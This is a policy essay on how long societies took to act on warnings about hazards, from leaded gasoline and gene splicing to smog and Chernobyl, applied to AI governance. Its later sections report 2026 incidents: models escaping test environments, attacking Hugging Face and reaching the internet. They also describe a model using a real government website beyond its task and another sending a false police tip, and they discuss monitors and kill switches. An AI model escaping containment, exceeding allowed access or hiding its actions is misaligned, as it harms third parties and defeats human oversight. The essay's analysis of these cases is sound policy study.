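Industry had long maintained that gasoline contributed almost nothing to the lead in people's bodies. The phase-down tested this. Between 1976 and 1980 the lead used in American gasoline fell by half, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37%. The decline continued as leaded gasoline disappeared:

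| Year | Average blood lead of American children (micrograms per decilitre) |
|---|---|
| 1976 | 13.7 |
| 1991 | 3.2 |
| 2000 | 2.0 |

In the late 1970s, 78% of American children aged one to five had at least 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, a level that health authorities later treated as a cause for concern. By the early 1990s, only 4% did. Manufacturers also removed lead from food cans and household paint in this period, so the removal of lead from gasoline does not explain the whole decline. But blood lead also fell in other countries as they removed lead from gasoline, so gasoline was very likely a major source.

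### The lead times

The table gives the lead times in years. In the 1973 row, the confirmed warning is the EPA's finding that lead from cars endangered public health.

| Start | US phase-down rule, 1973 | US ban, 1996 | European ban, 2000 | Last country, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark's letter, 1922 | 51 | 74 | 78 | 99 |
| Henderson's prediction, 1925 | 48 | 71 | 75 | 96 |
| Patterson's estimates, 1965 | 8 | 31 | 35 | 56 |
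| EPA's finding, 1973 | 0 | 23 | 27 | 48 |
| Needleman's study, 1979 | −6 | 17 | 21 | 42 |

The most useful figures for comparison, counted from Clark's letter in 1922, are about 50 years to the first lasting restriction, 74 to a national ban and 99 to the end of sales worldwide. Cities and states imposed bans in 1924, only two years after the letter, but these did not last, and New York City's ended after just over three years. There was no delay between the confirmed warning and the first restriction only because the government investigated so late, as it did with asbestos.

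Clark's warning was early, specific and correct, and alternatives existed, but a lasting limit took half a century, compared with four years for CFCs in American spray cans. Molina and Rowland's warning about CFCs won official endorsement within two years, whereas the scientists who doubted leaded gasoline in 1925 had no independent research to rely on. Until 1970, no federal agency had a clear mandate to protect the public from such hazards.

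We cannot know how much sooner independent research would have ended the use of lead, but the relevant evidence could have been gathered long before 1979. In 1943 the physician Randolph Byers reported lasting behaviour problems in 20 children who had apparently recovered from lead poisoning. According to Kovarik, the lead industry offered him research money and threatened to sue when he refused it. Byers did not continue the work, and Needleman published his study of teeth 36 years later.

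## Comparing fast and slow cases and placing AI among them

Half a century passed between the first warning about leaded gasoline and a lasting American limit. National safety guidelines for gene splicing came in 1976, only three years after a public warning. A fair estimate of how long societies will take to act on AI warnings has to draw on both fast and slow cases, and on hazards that governments have still not controlled.

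### Recombinant DNA, 1971 to 1976

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could turn laboratory-grown human cells cancerous. Microbiologists who heard of the plan urged him to drop it, and he did in early 1972. Many of the scientists splicing genes had trained as biochemists and had never learned how to avoid infecting themselves, according to *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010).

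The worry became public in 1973. At a conference that June, Herbert Boyer described an enzyme that made it much easier to join DNA from different species. Participants asked the US National Academy of Sciences to study the hazard, and *Science* published their letter in September. A committee under Berg met for one day in April 1974, and in July it asked scientists everywhere to postpone the most dangerous experiments. Nobody could enforce this moratorium, but Grace (2015) found in *The Asilomar Conference* that everyone seems to have observed it.

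In February 1975, 153 people, including 16 journalists and four lawyers, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how recombinant DNA research could resume. Berg later recalled that the debate turned when someone suggested grading experiments by risk. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, described four levels of precaution. The lowest required lab coats and banned eating, and the highest required air locks, showers and filtered or incinerated exhaust air. They also wanted scientists to put off a few experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

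The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, issued stricter guidelines than these on 23 June 1976. They applied to its own laboratories and to the researchers it funded (NIH, 1976). NIH had no legal power over anyone else, and Congress passed none of the bills that would have regulated the research. The guidelines still count as a first restriction, because few academic biologists could do without NIH money and companies followed the rules voluntarily. The lead time is three years from the 1973 letter, or five from the objections to Berg's experiment.

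Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, calls the case's status "near-mythic". But the danger turned out to be almost non-existent, and NIH loosened the rules as evidence of safety came in. The scientists never had to decide whether to give up their field permanently to protect the public, and Grace is unsure what they would have chosen. The scientists wanted to continue their experiments and avoid outside regulation. They also left biological weapons off the agenda.

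### The year 2000 problem

Most older computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they could not tell 2000 from 1900. In the late 1950s, Robert Bemer, a programmer at IBM, created a way to write four-digit years, but programmers ignored it. He published warnings in 1971 and 1979 and was mocked for them, according to Time's *The History And The Hype*. In an oral history from Columbia Engineering, the consultant Peter de Jager recalls that nobody was working on the problem in 1989. His 1993 magazine article, "Doomsday 2000", finally drew attention to it.

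Congress held its first hearing on the Year 2000 computer problem in April 1996. Later that year it ordered the Defense Department to assess the risk and buy computers that could handle the date change (Nunno, *Year 2000 Problem*, 1999). In March 1998 government auditors still expected some critical federal systems to miss the deadline. The date change caused hundreds of faults but no serious disruption, and the United States had spent about $100 billion on the problem (Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, *Y2K Aftermath*, 2000).

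The first law came three years after de Jager's article and 25 years after Bemer's first warning. The repairs were finished six years after the article and 28 years after the warning. The case is therefore fast only if the 22 years between the warning and the article are left out.

Some commentators later called the problem a hoax, and countries that started their repairs late had surprisingly little trouble. The committee says this was because these countries copied fixes from those that had started early, and many simply set their clocks back. It also admits that experts overestimated part of the danger. In late 1998 they expected 2 to 3% of the chips built into machinery to fail, but tests a year later pointed to 0.001%. The committee had spent almost two years promoting the repairs, so its verdict that the money was well spent is not neutral. But Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at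 SRI International, agrees that many critical systems would have failed without the work.

### Tobacco and climate change

In 1912 the physician Isaac Adler noted that lung tumours were rising along with cigarette smoking. *Maintaining momentum*, a history of lung cancer in America, describes this as the first formal suggestion of a link. German researchers compared the smoking habits of lung cancer patients and healthy people in 1939 and 1943, but scientists writing in English rarely cited their work until much later, partly because of the war, according to *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation*. *Medicine and the Public* recounts that in Britain, a 1947 study that pointed to cigarettes had little influence because doctors did not yet accept statistical correlation as an explanation of disease.

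In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill published a study showing a strong association between smoking and lung cancer. Britain's Royal College of Physicians endorsed the link in 1962, and the US Surgeon General followed in 1964 after an advisory committee had consulted more than 7,000 articles (Ruble 2014, *Read the Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking and health*). Britain banned cigarette advertising on television in 1965, 53 years after Adler's suggestion and 15 after Doll and Hill's study. A World Health Organization treaty followed in 2003. It leaves much of the detail to each government, and tobacco still kills more than seven million people a year, by the organisation's estimate. But smoking rates have fallen in most countries, so by a lenient standard the treaty could count as an adequate response, 91 years after Adler's suggestion.

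The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that carbon dioxide would warm the earth, but he expected the warming to be pleasant, so his paper was not a warning. President Lyndon Johnson's science advisers warned in 1965 that burning fossil fuels might change the climate harmfully. A National Academy of Sciences panel confirmed in 1979 that the warming could be large. The European Union began to cap emissions from power stations and heavy industry in 2005, 40 years after the advisers' warning. Nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement of 2015, but each sets its own target and is not legally bound to meet it. Global emissions from fossil fuels reached a record high in 2025.

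### The eight cases together

The last two columns count from the plausible warning. A plus sign marks a censored case, with its minimum as of 2026.

| Case | Plausible warning | Confirmed warning | Observed harm | First restriction | Binding agreement | Adequate limit | Years to first restriction | Years to adequate limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | 1973 | 1974 | None | 1976 | None | 1976 | 3 | 3 |
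| CFCs | 1974 | 1976 | 1985 | 1978 | 1987 | 1990–1992 | 4 | 16–18 |
| Nuclear arsenals | 1945 | 1946 | 1945 | 1963 | 1968 | None that lasted | 18 | 81+ |
| Year 2000 problem | 1971 | 1997 | 2000 (minor) | 1996 | None | 1999 | 25 | 28 |
| Asbestos | 1898 | 1930 | 1930 | 1931 | None | Not yet | 33 | 128+ |
| Climate change | 1965 | 1979 | 1995 | 2005 | None | Not yet | 40 | 61+ |
| Leaded gasoline | 1922 | 1973 | 1979 | 1973 | None | 2021 | 51 | 99 |
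| Tobacco | 1912 | 1962 | 1939 | 1965 | 2003 | Not yet | 53 | 114+ |

Some entries fit the definitions only loosely. For the year 2000 problem, the "adequate limit" is the completion of repairs rather than a rule. For leaded gasoline, it is the end of sales in the last country, a stricter standard than the one used for the other cases. Recombinant DNA was so safe that almost any limit would have been adequate.

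### What the unfinished cases do to the median

Societies eventually placed some restriction on all eight hazards. The median time to a first restriction was 29 years, halfway between the fourth and fifth cases.

The median time to an adequate limit is harder, because four of the eight cases are unfinished. There are three ways to handle them:

- **Leave them out.** The finished cases took 3, 17 (the midpoint for CFCs), 28 and 99 years. The median is 22.5 years.
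- **Count each at its minimum.** The list becomes 3, 17, 28, 61, 81, 99, 114 and 128. The median is 71 years, which can only rise as the unfinished cases drag on.
- **Use the Kaplan–Meier method**, which medical researchers use when a trial ends before they know what will happen to every patient. After 28 years, three of the eight hazards are under control and five (62.5%) are not. Climate change and nuclear arsenals then drop out of the count at 61 and 81 years, because nobody knows what will happen to them after that. Three cases remain when leaded gasoline ends at 99 years, so the uncontrolled share falls by a third, to about 42%. It passes 50% at that point, so the median is 99 years.

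Leaving out the unfinished cases, as lists of past successes do, therefore shortens the estimate by a factor of at least three.

But none of these medians is very reliable. The Kaplan–Meier figure depends entirely on one case, leaded gasoline. Dating the year 2000 warning from de Jager's article instead of Bemer's lowers the median of the finished cases from 22.5 years to 11.5. The eight cases are all famous, so they are not a random sample of technological hazards, and even if they were, a 93% confidence interval for the median would run from 17 years to at least 114. The safest conclusion is that CFCs were among the quicker cases on either measure, so the thirteen years to the Montreal Protocol are an optimistic guide to AI.

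### A search for people who acted early

Lead times show how long societies took to respond, but not whether anyone has prepared well for a danger that was still far off. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely effects of advanced AI, looked for examples of such preparation, using Leo Szilárd's attempt to keep nuclear fission secret as its model. For its *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), one researcher spent about 30 minutes on each of 20 leads, which ranged from the Swiss army's mountain fortifications to a fungus that threatens bananas.

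The researcher scored each case from 0 to 10 on seven criteria and took a weighted average. Of the 44 points of weight, 20 went to how many years ahead people had acted, and 10 went to a lack of feedback, meaning few chances to find out whether the effort was working. The other 14 were split among the complexity of the prediction, the novelty of the threat, its severity, how specific the solution was, and how little support the effort had from other scientists.

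None of the candidate cases was a clear example of prescient action, though six seemed worth further study. Szilárd scored 7.2. The highest-scoring new case, Alexander Fleming's 1945 warning that bacteria would become resistant to antibiotics, scored 7.1. The year 2000 problem and Asilomar both scored between 5.7 and 5.8. Clair Patterson's work on lead scored 3.7 because the metal was already in the air. Most of the people in these cases also had plenty of feedback. Emergency planners in New Orleans, for example, could learn from earlier storms before Hurricane Katrina.

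AI Impacts calls its ratings highly subjective and uncertain. More than half the cases could have outscored Szilárd's if the researcher had taken the high end of each estimate. At least one judgement looks wrong, because the survey dates the first penicillin-resistant bacteria to more than 20 years after Fleming's warning, when doctors were already reporting resistant staphylococci in the 1940s. Good examples may still exist, since a search of 10 to 20 hours can only show that they are hard to find.

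The abundance of feedback in the survey may mean that feedback is common, in which case people working on AI safety will get some too. Or AI may be an exception, because the first serious failure of a very capable system could be one that nobody can correct. The survey does not show which is true.

### Five explanations of speed

Writers usually explain fast action by one of five conditions. The ratings below are rough judgements about the period before the first restriction.

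| Case | Few producers | Known substitute | Cheap action | Visible harm | Control by one profession or regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| CFCs (in sprays) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Nuclear arsenals | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Year 2000 problem | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Asbestos | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Climate change | No | Partly | No | Yes | No |
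| Leaded gasoline | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes, by industry |
| Tobacco | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| **AI** | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No |

Eight cases are too few to isolate the effect of any one of the five conditions. The table is more useful for ruling out simple explanations.

**Few producers.** Two countries owned nearly all nuclear weapons, and a handful of companies made lead additives and cigarettes, yet action was slow in all three cases. By contrast, millions of organisations repaired their own computers before the 2000 deadline. A rule is easier to enforce on a few producers, but they can also resist it together more easily.

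A few companies in the United States and China train the frontier AI models. The supply chain is even more concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest circuits. Inspectors could therefore count the chips and the machines. But once a developer releases an open-weight model, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did in January 2025, anyone with suitable computers can run it. The rivalry between the United States and China is also closer to the nuclear case than to CFCs.

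**Known substitutes.** The hazards that people dealt with quickly all had a technical solution. At Asilomar, the biologist Sydney Brenner suggested breeding bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, which let the research continue. Alternatives to leaded gasoline also existed, but the company selling the lead additive denied it. A substitute seems to speed action only when decision-makers know about it and someone influential stands to gain from it, as General Motors did from unleaded gasoline once it had chosen the catalytic converter.

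AI has no accepted substitute. Yoshua Bengio has proposed building systems that explain and predict but do not pursue goals of their own. Such a system could serve the same purpose as Brenner's bacteria if it worked well enough. For now, companies are competing to sell agents that act by themselves, and these will be hard to replace with a safer design that does less.

How quickly societies act seems to depend more on who pays and who benefits than on the total cost. Berg had spent only tens of thousands of dollars on making his laboratory safe, which fits the idea that cheap measures come quickly, but the $100 billion spent on the year 2000 problem does not. A bank that repaired its computers protected itself whatever other banks did, whereas a government that gave up its nuclear weapons first would have left itself vulnerable.

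By this standard, AI developers are more likely to adopt testing and accident reporting quickly than to slow down. Testing and reporting require little sacrifice, and developers have their own reasons to want reliable products. But a developer that slows down alone loses ground, while everyone shares the benefit. In 2023 more than 30,000 people signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, but no leading developer paused. The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Grace cites, suspects that even biologists would find a voluntary agreement harder now because competition and commercial pressure have grown.

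**Visible harm.** Quick action did not depend on people seeing the damage. Biologists, the American regulators of CFC sprays and the programmers of the 1990s all acted before the harm they feared had appeared, while the refinery deaths of 1924 interrupted sales of leaded gasoline only briefly. In the quick cases, the danger was specific and close. Berg's colleagues were worried about experiments they could do the following week, and David Baltimore, one of the Asilomar organisers, said that they spent little time on dangers five or more years away. Programmers had a fixed deadline. A real accident can still help. British support for the gene-splicing moratorium was especially strong because smallpox had escaped from a London laboratory in 1973 and killed two people.

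Some harm from AI is already visible. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to carry out most of the steps in a spying campaign. Such incidents give regulators something specific to work on and provide the feedback that AI Impacts found in most of its cases. The warning that people could lose control of AI lacks both a date and an agreed mechanism, the features that prompted people to act in 1974 and the late 1990s.

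**Control by one profession or regulator** explains the speed of action on recombinant DNA better than any other condition. The field was small, its leaders signed the call for a moratorium, and most of them depended on one public funder. But the same kind of control can also delay action, as it did when Robert Kehoe dominated research on lead. Scientists can also misjudge their own work without any commercial motive. Berg and others noticed that biologists tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's were dangerous.

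In 2015 Grace wrote that AI researchers rarely led efforts to reduce AI's risks, but Bengio and other prominent researchers now do. They have far less leverage than NIH had in 1976, because private companies pay for frontier models and employ many of the people who understand them best. So, like Ethyl, the companies have both the evidence and a commercial interest in how others interpret it. A government could still gain leverage like NIH's by controlling access to chips, but it would need other governments' cooperation to bind developers abroad.

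Where AI falls among these cases therefore depends on the rule. Requirements to test models and report incidents resemble the laboratory guidelines of 1976, and a lead time of a few years is realistic. A limit on model capabilities is more like nuclear arms control, where 18 years passed before the first restriction and no adequate limit has lasted.

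## Focusing events that ended long inaction

Some disasters have ended decades of delay within months. Political scientists call such a disaster a focusing event, meaning a sudden, visible event that moves a known problem to the top of the political agenda. Visible harm does not guarantee quick action, however. The refinery deaths of 1924 did not bring it for leaded gasoline. If action on AI also follows a focusing event, the time to effective rules will depend heavily on when that event comes and whether anyone has a workable proposal ready.

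### Kingdon's three streams and Birkland's tests

The political scientist John Kingdon introduced the term "focusing event" in a 1984 book on how issues reach the US government's agenda. He described three largely independent streams of activity: problems competing for officials' attention, proposals that specialists have worked out, and politics, including elections, interest groups and the public mood. A new law becomes possible when somebody joins all three during a brief "window of opportunity". A disaster can open the window, but Kingdon thought it usually had to confirm an existing worry or come soon after a similar event.

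Kingdon's evidence came from interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) notes that every mention of aviation accidents in those interviews dated from 1979, after a mid-air collision over San Diego and the crash of a DC-10 in Chicago. This is good evidence that disasters change what officials talk about, but weaker evidence that they change the law.

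The political scientist Thomas Birkland made the idea of a focusing event easier to test. He defined a *potential* focusing event as one that is sudden, fairly rare, and harmful or suggestive of greater harm to come. The harm falls on a particular place or group, and officials and the public learn of the event at almost the same time. The word "potential" matters because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will attract. Without it, the theory would be circular, since only events that had led to action would count. In *After Disaster*, Birkland compared the size of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, using measures such as deaths or the cost of damage, with the change in attention that followed.

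Birkland has since called his original theory "at best incomplete". He had measured how much attention people paid to an event but not what they said about it, and had assumed that a disaster would draw attention to its own causes. The attacks of 11 September 2001 succeeded partly because airport screening was lax and cockpit doors did not lock, which aviation experts already knew. Congress addressed both problems, but within seven weeks of the attacks it also passed the Patriot Act, many of whose provisions conservatives had wanted for years. The official inquiry did not report until 2004. Governments in a hurry may therefore adopt whatever proposals are ready, whether or not they deal with what went wrong.

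### London, thalidomide and Chernobyl

For five days from 5 December 1952, cold, still air trapped coal smoke over London. The government first estimated about 4,000 deaths. Later researchers put the figure nearer 12,000 because they included deaths in the following weeks that officials had blamed on influenza. The Belgian pathologist Jean Firket had warned in 1936 that a fog like this could cause 3,200 sudden deaths in London. He calculated the figure after studying a similar fog that killed about 60 people in Belgium's Meuse valley.

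The British government was slow to see a need for new legislation. Harold Macmillan, the housing minister, told colleagues in 1953 that they could not do very much but could seem to be very busy. A committee of inquiry recommended strict limits on smoke in November 1954, and a backbench MP, Gerald Nabarro, introduced his own bill to press the government to act. He withdrew it when ministers promised a government bill. The Clean Air Act became law in July 1956 and let local councils restrict smoke from homes, with grants to help people replace their fireplaces. Manchester had already tried the idea, having obtained powers to create smokeless zones in 1946. Despite the Act, another smog killed several hundred Londoners in December 1962.

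Thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in 1957, caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children worldwide. The manufacturer withdrew it in West Germany in November 1961, after the paediatrician Widukind Lenz linked it to the defects. It never went on general sale in the United States, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve it without better evidence of safety.

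The American law that followed had begun as a response to other problems. In December 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver opened hearings on high drug prices and on drugs that did not work as advertised. He introduced a bill in April 1961, but by June 1962 other senators had cut much of it. On 15 July *The Washington Post* reported how Kelsey had kept thalidomide off the market. President Kennedy signed a strengthened bill 87 days later.

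The 1962 law required companies to prove that their drugs worked. Thalidomide did work as a sedative, and a 1938 law already required evidence of safety, so this requirement would not have prevented the disaster. The new rules on drug trials were more relevant. An American company had distributed thalidomide to about 20,000 patients as an experimental drug, and the law gave the government more control over such trials and generally required patients' consent. The final law left out Kefauver's proposals on drug patents.

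The Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident two days later, after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. On 26 September governments adopted two conventions in Vienna. One requires countries to notify others of accidents that could spread radiation across borders, and the other sets out how they can request and provide help. The International Atomic Energy Agency had published voluntary guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985, so the negotiators had existing texts to work from. Chatham House, a London research institute, also credits the agency with giving governments a place to negotiate.

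Neither convention made reactors safer. A treaty on the safety of nuclear power plants came only in 1994, eight years after the accident. The warnings were much older. A 1957 study for the US Atomic Energy Commission estimated that a catastrophic reactor accident could kill 3,400 people.

The table divides each lead time into the wait for the disaster and the response to it:

| Case | Chosen warning | Wait for the event | Response after the event | Total lead time |
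|---|---|---|---|---|
| London smog | Firket's calculation, 1936 | 16 years | 3 years 7 months | 20 years |
| Thalidomide | Kefauver's hearings, December 1959 | 1 year 11 months | 11 months | 2 years 10 months |
| Chernobyl | American accident study, 1957 | 29 years | 5 months | 29 years |

The writer John Evelyn complained in 1661 that coal smoke was damaging Londoners' lungs, and counting from that complaint would make the London lead time 295 years. The lead time in the thalidomide row is the least certain, because Kefauver's hearings were about weak American drug law in general, not birth defects. The response times are much more certain, because the disasters and the laws have exact dates.

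In the London and Chernobyl cases, most of the time between warning and action passed before the disaster. Past averages are therefore a poor guide to any new hazard, because nobody chose when those disasters would happen. Faster legislatures would have shortened the delay only slightly, unless they had acted on the warning alone.

### Disasters that changed little

These three cases appear here because a law followed, so they cannot show how often disasters lead to laws. An earlier London fog, in early 1880, killed more than a thousand people, but Parliament left smoke from homes almost unregulated for another 76 years. By 1952 there were smokeless zones to copy, and more households could use coke, gas or electricity instead of coal.

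School shootings in the United States are a harder case for the theory, because proposals for gun control were ready and the public was horrified. Birkland and Regina Lawrence found that after the Columbine shooting of 1999, people blamed guns, violent entertainment, careless parents and underfunded schools. Congress settled on harsher penalties and money for school security, which were within its powers and easier to agree on. The first major federal gun law in nearly 30 years came in June 2022, a month after a shooting in Uvalde, Texas, and 23 years after Columbine.

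That history fits a finding cited in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) that single events seldom create an opportunity for change. Opportunities tend to arise as people accumulate experience of the same problem. *During Disaster* also examines COVID-19, which many commentators had called a focusing event. The pandemic dominated the news and Congress, but it was neither sudden nor confined to one place, and experts had expected something like it. By early 2021 it had not produced lessons that governments could readily apply to similar hazards.

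Sometimes a disaster gets credit for a change that was already under way. Birkland cites research that the American nuclear industry's political position had collapsed by 1974, five years before the Three Mile Island accident, which many people believe ended the industry's growth. He also found that nuclear companies were eager to discuss the accident before Congress, because they could present it as proof that their backup systems worked. Oil companies, by contrast, tried to avoid discussing the *Exxon Valdez* spill, which covered Alaskan wildlife in oil in March 1989. Congress ended a long deadlock and passed an oil pollution law 17 months later.

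When disasters led to new rules, the response usually took between a few months and four years. The test ban after the Cuban missile crisis and the treaty after the discovery of the ozone hole also fall within this range. In all these cases, officials had a draft, a working example or unfinished negotiations to build on. A ready proposal seems nearly necessary for a fast response, but the school shootings show that it is not enough.

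### Chatham House's study of crises

Chatham House has applied this history to AI by comparing the responses to three crises, using interviews and published research. It believes that binding international governance of AI has stalled and that only a significant disruption is likely to break the deadlock.

After the financial crisis of 2007–08, governments strengthened banking rules worldwide. Every major economy was suffering at once, experts understood how the damage spread, and central banks and finance ministries already had the authority to act. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and disrupted British hospitals. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but no international institution was responsible for the problem, and few international rules resulted. COVID-19 did far more damage than either, with more than seven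 million officially recorded deaths. But governments argued over its origin, put their own vaccine supplies first and left much of the later Pandemic Agreement vague or non-binding.

Chatham House concludes that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if its cause is clear, it hurts all the major powers about equally, and it happens in a field with trusted experts and working institutions. These conditions are reasonable, but three cases are too few to show which matter most, and the researchers already knew the outcomes when they identified the conditions. The equal-harm condition is still worrying for AI, because an accident that mainly hurt one country, and that its rivals could blame on that country's own companies, might lead to accusations instead of a treaty.

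### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

AI had already caused visible trouble in 2025, including the spying campaign that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state. The incident closest to a focusing event happened in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flawed software when the models broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers called it the first real case of the loss of control that researchers had long worried about. The immediate damage was limited. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible.

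OpenAI had internal warnings before the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI's technical report, which acknowledged that staff had missed or failed to act on several signs that models were escaping their test environments. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a *New York Times* report that two employees had told executives months before the incident that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move quickly to release the models on time. After months of delay in acting on that warning, the response to the incident took weeks.

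On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which the model receives a score for its attempts. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold. It had begun to monitor more of its training and testing, which took roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. OpenAI acted partly because of the July incident and partly because it had early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might be capable of extremely serious cyberattacks.

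The second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and covered the training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. A research model had found a gap in the restrictions on its training environment, gained limited access to the internet and used it to ask an outside chatbot a question. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch had failed.

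During this pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for developers to prepare structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In November, OpenAI described its new arrangements in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to a summary by 日本時事新聞, frontier training now takes place without an internet connection, and teams of the company's strongest models keep trying to break out so that staff can find weaknesses. A central control system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. A model must also pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release.

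These changes support the view that an alarming but limited failure can prompt quick action. OpenAI's pauses resemble the gene-splicing moratorium of 1974, which covered a whole field, but they applied to only one company, which decided for itself when to resume. The September escape also showed that the first round of improvements had left a gap, though the monitoring was good enough to find it.

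### The government's response

The American government has acted more slowly and, so far, with little legal force. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, reports that some members of Congress were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill by August. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that the July incident did not meet California's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but EU rules did not require an independent investigation.

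In October, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the real State Department website during testing in May and August. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of an American visa form, but when the copy failed to load, it found the real site. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that within days a White House task force said developers must disclose such incidents immediately, and put a senior defence official in charge of designing a reporting process. The next day, three federal agencies published ten recommended practices for preventing and handling incidents.

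The agencies had probably started writing their recommendations before Anthropic's disclosure, so their response was probably slower than it looks. They also adapted existing cybersecurity guidance, as NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) shows. As with the nuclear conventions, the quickest step was the one officials already had a model for, and it dealt with reporting rather than the technology itself. Unlike the conventions, the practices are voluntary.

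### The dispute over warning shots

In debates about AI, a *warning shot* is a failure serious enough to alarm people but small enough for society to recover from. OpenAI called the July incident a warning shot. People who expect such failures to bring AI under control can cite it because it was public, did limited damage and changed the company's behaviour. Sceptics doubt that later failures will be as clear or as harmless, or that people will keep paying attention.

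Observers disagreed even about how to interpret the July incident. Kate Klonick, a legal scholar, rejected the idea that AI had "gone rogue" and warned in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026) that self-serving hype was steering regulators towards the wrong fixes. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, argued that OpenAI had simply failed to restrict its agents properly, and that commentators had accepted the industry's story about how powerful the agents were. Marcus, who was far more alarmed, wanted OpenAI's management replaced.

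Higgins is right that the restrictions were inadequate, but this does not make the models' ability to exploit them less dangerous. The disagreement matters because each diagnosis leads to a different remedy, such as better alignment research, ordinary computer security or legal liability for executives. The school shootings also prompted many different explanations. Such disagreement need not prevent action, though. Birkland argues that some ambiguity helps politicians compromise, because groups can support the same law for different reasons.

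People may also get used to AI failures. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay on the July incident, expresses surprise that anyone was surprised. It cites a report that Claude had helped attackers break into a large Mexican water utility and, without being asked, had identified the systems that controlled its physical equipment. By early August, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed security incidents involving their models. Repeated incidents could help prompt action, since experience of a problem tends to build up before governments act. But Birkland also suggests that in fields where such events are common, one more adds little new information. The October measures came after several incidents, which slightly favours the view that their effect accumulates, but a few months of evidence is too little to be sure.

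An alarming event can also push governments in the wrong direction. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, and Americans responded by trying to advance faster. Within a year, Congress had approved a large spending programme for scientific education. A frightening demonstration of a rival country's AI could similarly lead a government to speed up its own AI development.

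The most serious objection is that the warning may come too late, because small failures help only if somebody notices them. According to Hoefer, another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and the company did not detect it until late September. A more capable model that concealed its actions might cause fewer visible accidents just as the possible damage grew. But many developers are testing many models, and even a model that usually hides its mistakes could be caught once.

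It is too soon to say that the July attack on Hugging Face has failed as a warning shot, because Birkland looks for an event's effects over the following two years. Governments adopted two binding conventions within five months of Chernobyl, whereas five months after the attack there is no comparable agreement on AI. But a law that took as long as the one after thalidomide would not pass until June 2027, and one that took as long as the Clean Air Act would pass in early 2030.

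## Counting the harm that continues after action

Scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to return to its 1980 condition in about 2066, 79 years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol. A lead time does not include those years. The ozone loss that continues during them is an example of hazard momentum, which is harm that continues or grows after action because of what people have already released or built.

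### Why a stock outlasts its source

CFCs damage the ozone layer according to how much of them is in the air, not how much factories released this year. Let *S* be the stock in the air in tonnes, *E* the yearly release in tonnes, and *τ* (tau) the lifetime, which is the average number of years a molecule stays in the air. Then

d*S*/d*t* = *E* − *S*/*τ*.

The left side is how fast the stock grows. Each year people add *E* tonnes and natural processes remove a fraction 1/*τ* of the stock. CFC-12, a common refrigerant, has a lifetime of more than 100 years, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), so natural processes remove less than 1% of it a year.

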